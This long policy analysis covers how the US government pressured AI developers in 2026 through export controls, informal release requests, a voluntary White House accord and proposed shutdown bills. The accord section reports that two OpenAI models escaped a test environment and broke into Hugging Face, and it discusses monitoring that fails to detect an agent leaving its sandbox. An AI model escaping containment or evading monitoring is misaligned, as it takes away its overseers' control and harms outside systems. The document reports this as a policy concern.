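A software maker can usually patch a flaw without making the program less useful to honest customers, but blocking a jailbreak can also block legitimate requests. When Anthropic blocked "fix this code", it blocked some people who only wanted their code fixed. A high CVSS score is a reason to patch sooner, but a company responding to a high jailbreak score should also consider how much the fix will limit legitimate use.

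Resilient Cyber also objects that companies are writing the scale used to score their own models, and would prefer a neutral body to run it. One candidate is OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader system for AI flaws with founding members from NIST, the NSA and Anthropic. The author is also a founding member, so he has a stake in the choice. The objection is still sound, because a company with a billion-dollar product offline will be tempted to find a capability gain of 0.

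By late November 2026 Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft, but it had begun to use the scale's terms. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That statement does not rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, "high".

The draft also sets no level at which a government should act. If it had existed on 12 June, Lutnick and Anthropic would still have had to decide what to do about Fable 5. But they would first have had to settle whether other models could do the same things, a narrower question they could have answered by running those models.

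### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government on AI protocols, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. These conditions are very broad. In his public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls because of the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Anthropic's new classifier limits what such a person can do with Fable 5 but doesn't block their access, and the company had announced no new way to check who its users were.

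Anthropic published four more detailed commitments of its own and acknowledged that they combined existing work with new proposals.

| Commitment | What already existed | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to important new models and their safeguards | CAISI had tested both before release | A promise of "expanded" access, with Anthropic staff assigned to work beside the testers |
| Fast sharing of information about jailbreaks and misuse | Joint work on jailbreaks since at least 2025 | Advance copies of threat reports, and membership of the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws |
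| Resources for joint research | Technical help during tests | Dedicated teams and a "significant" share of computing power |
| A common industry standard | Work with other companies through industry bodies | A promise to develop a voluntary security and testing standard with the government and competitors |

The computing power may be the most valuable of these. CAISI can afford little of its own, so even an allocation that is small by Anthropic's standards could greatly increase the testing it can do, though it would also make CAISI more dependent on a company it is supposed to examine. Early access may matter less because it mostly continued what Anthropic was already doing.

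Anthropic didn't put numbers on any of its commitments. It didn't say how many days of early access it would give, how much computing power it would provide or how quickly it would report a jailbreak. This leaves the company a lot of freedom, but it also makes it hard to prove that it has kept its word if officials become unhappy with it again.

Anthropic was probably most willing to commit to an industry standard. It had already called for rules that apply to every developer, and a common standard would place the same burdens on its competitors. It might well have offered to share some of the information anyway, because it wants the government's help against attackers.

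The rest was less voluntary, because although no law required Anthropic to lend the government staff or computing power, the public could not use its newest model while it negotiated. It could have refused and sued, but Fable 5 would have stayed offline for longer. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models again, could have interfered with the sale. The June executive order let companies choose whether to join the clearinghouse, but Anthropic made that choice under pressure, while it was trying to get an export control lifted.

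Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. His wording fits a licensing system better than a voluntary one.

At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. The order calls that path voluntary, but a developer that heard Kessler's answer would have good reason to think it could lose its foreign customers if it didn't follow the path.

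## Government requests without a legal order

Between June and September 2026, US officials made at least three requests of AI developers without issuing a legal order. They asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, pressed Meta to submit its models for review, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did. Nobody appears to have published the text of any of these requests. The public knows about them from leaks, unnamed officials and the companies' own statements.

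### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI began a limited preview two days later.

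WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. They said they couldn't share details of how officials made their choices. Altman told his staff that officials would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. These accounts may all describe the same procedure. If OpenAI removes customers that officials object to, the officials in effect have a veto. It's not known whether they objected to anyone.

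A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both saw the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's own tests partly support this. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench benchmark and used about a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). But when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. Mythos Preview's ability to do so had most worried Anthropic's researchers.

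The request is harder to justify for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI also held back. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and Luna as its cheapest option. Both had become better at hacking, so some caution may have been reasonable. It's unclear whether officials asked for limits on all three models or OpenAI chose to hold back the smaller two along with the third.

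OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. It said it complied because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". The company planned to add customers within a week, including some abroad. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The limit lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

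### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to the request. The voluntary process in the June executive order did not exist yet, and the request went further than that process, which lets the developer choose the public release date.

But OpenAI might have lost something by refusing. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick's export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI began its preview. Lutnick had signed that order, so he didn't need to threaten Altman to put pressure on him when they discussed OpenAI's launch. Wingrove and Metz wrote that OpenAI had limited the release "under pressure from the Trump administration".

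Some evidence suggests that OpenAI would have been cautious anyway. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut its models down. OpenAI already ran a programme called Daybreak, which gave selected organisations a model for cybersecurity. It also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. But even if OpenAI wanted a phased release, it plainly didn't want the government to keep vetting its customers.

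By a rough calculation, OpenAI might have had reason to comply even if it thought an export control unlikely. Complying delayed its launch by 13 days, while Anthropic's shutdown took Fable 5 offline for almost 19. If every lost day did equal harm, complying was the better choice only if OpenAI put the chance of a similar shutdown above about two in three. But on 26 June nobody knew that Anthropic's shutdown would end within days. If OpenAI expected a shutdown to last 60 days, a chance of about 22% would have been enough. The true threshold was probably lower still, because taking a product away from paying customers does more damage than launching it late.

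OpenAI also had little recourse. It had no written order to challenge, and if it had refused and received one, it would have faced the same obstacles in court as Anthropic. The limited release was legally voluntary, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for part of it. But the release is weak evidence of what the company would have accepted without the threat of an export control.

The administration has continued to describe such arrangements as voluntary. In July, CNBC reported that lists of early partners would need government approval from then on. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that an official denied that the government approves releases and called companies' participation voluntary. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 weeks earlier. Companies were also unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House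 made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic, according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News.

### The emails to Meta

The pressure on Meta was private until The New York Times reported it on 23 June. According to Reuters, four people told the newspaper that the administration had sent Meta confidential emails pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government. It had released its latest model, Muse Spark, in April.

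Meta replied that it shared the administration's goals and was working through the details. "We hope to sign the agreement soon," the company said (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) described the reviews as "voluntary, at least in name".

Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement since. Meta attended the 4 August White House meeting about the new testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, counted Meta among the companies taking part in the review process. But attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to hand over a model, and Fortune (2026) wrote that companies "may choose" to join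 the framework. The framework is separate from CAISI's agreements, and its rules might not cover Meta's models.

This request seems to have left the company the most freedom of the three. Meta had released Muse Spark without an agreement, and there is no public sign that officials punished it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could also speak to the president directly, as he had about the executive order in May, which gave Meta informal recourse that few companies have. But Anthropic's public model was offline when Meta said it hoped to sign, so Meta had a good reason to sound cooperative. If Meta has still not signed and has suffered nothing for it, that is evidence that a company can decline, at least when officials don't find its models alarming.

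### American tests before British ones

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. City AM reported it the next morning (Koopman 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with allies.

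The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks "alone". The timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just spent the week at the United Nations arguing that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety. He had met Trump there two days before Politico's report. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

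The senior official called this the policy for "every new frontier model", but UK AISI's record of early access in 2026 doesn't show a consistent policy of excluding the institute.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late August or early September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
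| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not publicly known |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | UK AISI reported on a pre-release version |

The evidence for the first two rows includes a minister's statement to the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested GPT-6 Astra early but had not received Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

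The official may still have been right, if the policy only required US agencies to test models first. The agencies could have finished testing GPT-6 Astra early enough for the British to test it before launch, but not Mythos 5.1. Officials may also have applied the policy more strictly to Anthropic's model, or introduced it between the two launches. None of the reports gives the date of the request.

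This also makes the two companies difficult to compare. Anthropic appears to have complied. It limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to others in the US and abroad. It told the British that no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to Astra, but that does not show it defied the White House, because the request may have come later or US testers may already have finished. It is not known whether OpenAI withheld Sol and Luna.

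### What UK AISI stood to lose

Early access lets UK AISI publish an independent assessment while people are still deciding how to respond to a model. It was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. Without early access, defenders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own claims for longer.

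Americans would have lost some protection too, because UK AISI had a better public record than CAISI of finding flaws in American models. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak and the company fixes it before launch, the fix also protects American users. CAISI is a poor substitute because it has only a few dozen technical staff for a growing number of models, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Waiting for a CAISI test may also leave a company no time for a British one before its launch date.

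Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, predicted more refusals and said that any UK strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes both. They are right about the dependence, but a British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the US government could still forbid the export, and a company subject to both laws might not sell the model in Britain.

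The White House soon changed its position. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, The Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In December UK AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. That report is the best public evidence that early access has resumed, but it doesn't show how long the testers had before launch or whether US agencies still went first.

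ONCD had not ordered the companies to comply, but the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could impose the same kind of restriction by law, when its export control barred UK AISI's British staff from using Fable 5. Britain had no comparable way to penalise a company for withholding a model, so a company that cared only about its own interests would have sided with Washington. Complying also did the companies little harm, since the British testers and the users they protect bore most of the loss. OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore have agreed without feeling threatened, which makes this request less clearly coercive than the one about GPT-5.6.

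### The case for asking first

A request can do less damage than an order. While OpenAI's limit was in force, approved customers could still use GPT-5.6, and the company could add foreign partners without applying for licences. Under an order, Anthropic had to shut down two models for everyone, including parts of the NSA. Officials can also withdraw a request as soon as they change their minds, as they did in the British case.

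In June officials had few good alternatives, because they had no finished framework and had just seen how poorly export controls work for a chatbot. Semafor made a related defence of the secrecy around the August framework, arguing that the government had no finished system to hide yet and comparing AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. The lack of a finished system is a fair excuse for improvising in June, but a weaker one for September, more than a month after the agencies finished their framework.

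The government may also have reasons it can't share. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a type of router that the US military uses. Officials would want to replace or repair the routers before anyone abroad had the model, but they could not explain this to OpenAI's sales staff, and perhaps not to the British government. The concern is strongest for the versions without safeguards that UK AISI often tests, because each laboratory that has access to one is another place where a spy could steal it.

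But a short delay adds only a little safety, because developers and agencies repair flaws slowly. Agencies might deal with the few most dangerous weaknesses in two or three weeks. They would need many months to secure most of their systems, and a delay that long would look much more like a licence requirement.

### The case against

Informal requests leave no public record. A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and didn't get it couldn't tell whether OpenAI had left it off the list or an official had removed it. Congress can't easily check whether officials used their influence well if it learns about a request from a newspaper. Officials could avoid much of this by taking an afternoon to write a one-page letter that sets out what they want, why and until when, with any secret reasons in a classified annex.

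There was also no published standard for what counted as "Mythos-like." The term could refer to a benchmark score, the ability to build a complete exploit, or an official's general impression. Sol seems to have had a comparable benchmark score but not the ability to build a complete exploit. A developer with a slightly weaker model can't tell whether to expect a request, so it may delay its launch to be safe or rush to launch before a request arrives.

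A company that objects has nobody to appeal to except the courts, which in the US can sometimes step in when officials use threats instead of orders. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had unlawfully pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. But a company would have to show that officials coerced it rather than persuaded it, and that they did so to suppress speech. OpenAI would have struggled to show either, and it could hardly have won such a case within 13 days.

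Informal requests also make it hard to tell whether the government treats competitors alike. Within two weeks, Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI got a request, although officials considered their models about equally capable. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported jailbreak, whereas officials could still ask OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic was also fighting the administration in court, and OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Without a written standard, neither company can show which of these differences mattered.

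## The White House accord and the proposals to put cooperation into law

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August the White House was working with companies on confidential safety measures. These included the testing framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. Lawmakers were already attacking the White House's approach as "ad-hoc", and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the secrecy annoyed some smaller AI labs. On 9 September a coalition letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation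 (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump to publish the framework, but three weeks later he published a different document.

### What six companies signed

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

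1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
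4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The words about hacking reflect the summer's events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

Suppose a company's monitoring software fails to detect an agent leaving its test environment. The internal team should discover the fault. If managers ignore the team because a launch is near, the auditor should find it too, and the board committee should hear about it from someone who doesn't work for those managers. Banks and other regulated businesses have long used this arrangement, according to the National Law Review.

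All four layers examine a company's controls, whereas CAISI and UK AISI mostly attack the models and their safeguards. An auditor could confirm that a company runs every test it promised without finding a jailbreak. None of the layers involves a government tester, so the accord can't replace the testing agreements.

The accord has no legal force, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or what an auditor must examine. Companies choose and pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the results. Some of the companies were already doing parts of what it asks for, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

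There may be one indirect way to enforce the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. That would work best for promises that are easy to check. The commission would have a case if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not what the accord calls "robust".

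The accord also sets no limits on the government. Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials could still use export controls against it as they did against Anthropic. Nothing in the accord would stop officials from sending another is-informed letter to a company that had passed every audit.

### What is due by January

The six signatories received their first dates on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's list.

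| Due date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

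The dates make the accord more useful, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standards to audit against. The board committees could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be very little compliance to review. There is also no date for a first audit report, so by February the companies could have met every deadline without an auditor having tested any of their controls.

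### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises before. In 2023, they and 10 other companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16, but xAI did not sign. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, protect the models' weights and share information about risks. Some of the promises were worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them. For example, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) commits companies to "work toward" information sharing.

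In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average there was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

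The study counted only public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets the same zero as one that leaves its weights unprotected. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies' security was poor, though it is much better evidence that the public couldn't tell how good the security was. The study can also overrate a company that describes a policy well but follows it badly.

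Even a high score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found some progress, such as more red-teaming, but noted that companies might have done this without the pledge. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump signed the accord, so it may likewise mean little under the next president.

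The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments in one respect, since a company either hires an auditor or doesn't. But it repeats their main weakness, because if companies keep the audit reports private, researchers who want to score the accord in 2028 will have even less evidence than Wang and her colleagues had.

### Who could block a model

Three states have gone further than the accord by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. It also requires published frameworks, along with incident reports within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315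 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Under these laws, the public and state officials learn more about a model, but the laws don't set up a procedure for blocking one. The proposals in Washington would create such a procedure. The table compares these proposals and gives their status in early December 2026.

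| Law or proposal | Status | Who may block a model | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody, under this law | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody, under this law | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Nobody, under this law | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, not passed | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
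| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, not law | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, not passed | The Department of Homeland Security | That a system could cause catastrophic harm |

The FRONTIER Act is the main bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon,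 by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

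Politico revealed Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. As reported, that list leaves out nuclear weapons, although Anthropic has built a classifier to stop its models from helping with them. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one at all.

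Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that officials could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion of damage, so officials could have used either bill against OpenAI's models only if they thought much worse harm was imminent.

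The larger difference is how hard it would be to get an order. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read Anthropic's draft and found that the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would then have to consider the harm to the developer and could not defer to the department's view. Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock added that it might make sense to limit the shutdown power if you didn't trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse it. Anthropic had reason to agree, since it had been through that kind of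 dispute twice in 2026.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a third approach, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, sponsored by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to be able to slow down or switch off their most advanced models. Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

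### The June order under each bill

The dispute over Fable 5 is a good test of these proposals because the facts are fairly well known. If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have acted that day, because the bill allows a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. But he would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time.

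The order would have had to describe where the risk came from, what Anthropic could do to fix it and what would end the restriction. Lutnick's actual letter did none of this. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, seen all the information he relied on and made him justify the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

However, Anthropic could not have gone to court straight away. The bill bars judges from suspending a provisional order, although a company may still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, Lutnick would have had 30 days to decide, and the order could have run for another week, or about 37 days in all. The real controls lasted 18 days, so the whole episode could have happened under the FRONTIER Act without a judge looking at the evidence.

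To keep the model offline for longer, Lutnick would have needed a final order with a written finding that a court could review. The order would have lasted 90 days, and he could have renewed it only by making a new finding. Amazon's report would have been poor support for such an order, since much weaker models could find the same flaws. But Anthropic could not have relied completely on that fact. The bill excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so an answer that people could also get from GPT-5.5 would not qualify.

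The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect, perhaps even an informal request like the one to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. But the rule depends on the government's reason for acting. When Lutnick used export controls in June, his stated reason was that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models. If a court accepted that reason as separate from catastrophic risk, he could use export controls again without following the bill's procedure.

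Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online, because the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a three-word request to fix some code created an imminent risk of disaster. Keeping the model online would have been the better result in June. But if a model really were about to help attackers shut down hospitals, the department might lose critical days ruling out every alternative before it could go to a judge. The FRONTIER Act handles such an emergency better, but it would be safer if a judge could review a provisional order within a week or two.

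### The case for staying voluntary

The accord moved faster than a statute could, though National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross exaggerated in claiming that formal rules would be out of date within 48 hours. The companies should have auditors about three months after signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law just to write the rules for licensing assessors.

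Cairncross also wants companies and officials to exchange information freely, which may be the best reason to keep some cooperation voluntary. In 2025 government testers found serious flaws because companies gave them unprotected models, internal rules and lists of known weaknesses. A company that could be fined for what it discloses may send lawyers to the weekly meeting instead of engineers. The FRONTIER Act could reduce this problem, since it would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and let companies remove trade secrets from the published versions. But it would also fine companies up to $1 million a day for violations, so they would probably still be more careful about what they wrote down.

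Cato adds that the accord lets companies choose their own auditors, which avoids the usual problems of government licensing. A licensing office can come to serve the industry it oversees, or protect established firms from new ones. But Bullock thinks that auditors without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. This problem seems more serious, because an auditor that depends on six possible customers has a strong reason to please them. Public companies choose and pay their own auditors too, but a regulator inspects those auditors' work.

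### The case for a statute

Obernolte says his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Applying the same rules to every developer matters because safety work takes time. If Anthropic delays a model for a month to fix a problem an auditor found, a competitor that hasn't signed the accord can launch first. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. Cato, which likes the accord, acknowledges that it would not bind a new frontier company that chose not to sign.

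In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argue that companies decide how much to disclose when openness is voluntary. The groups say that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They want the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check compliance. This is a strong argument for requiring incident reports, because companies have the most to gain from staying silent about their worst incidents.

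A statute would also give companies protections they lack now. The hearing, the time limits and the duty to give reasons in the FRONTIER Act would restrain the government. Even companies that dislike regulation may therefore be better off with a law than with a voluntary system in which officials can switch off their products.

The bill provides for fines and an emergency power, but nothing in between. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, because an official who can only wait or shut a model down will sometimes wait too long and sometimes call an ordinary problem an emergency.

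### Where the bills stand

The hardest political question is whether a federal law should override the state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. Anthropic's draft would also override state rules. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, pointed out that in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Anthropic later said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

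In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would also require audits of AI systems that help build new models. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

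Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a separate plan, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would make developers prove that they take reasonable care to prevent harm, and would give federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model. The talks had stalled by the day Trump signed the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

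Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. In September Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, but two weeks later he signed an accord that says it "may make sense" to turn its four layers into law over time. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted.
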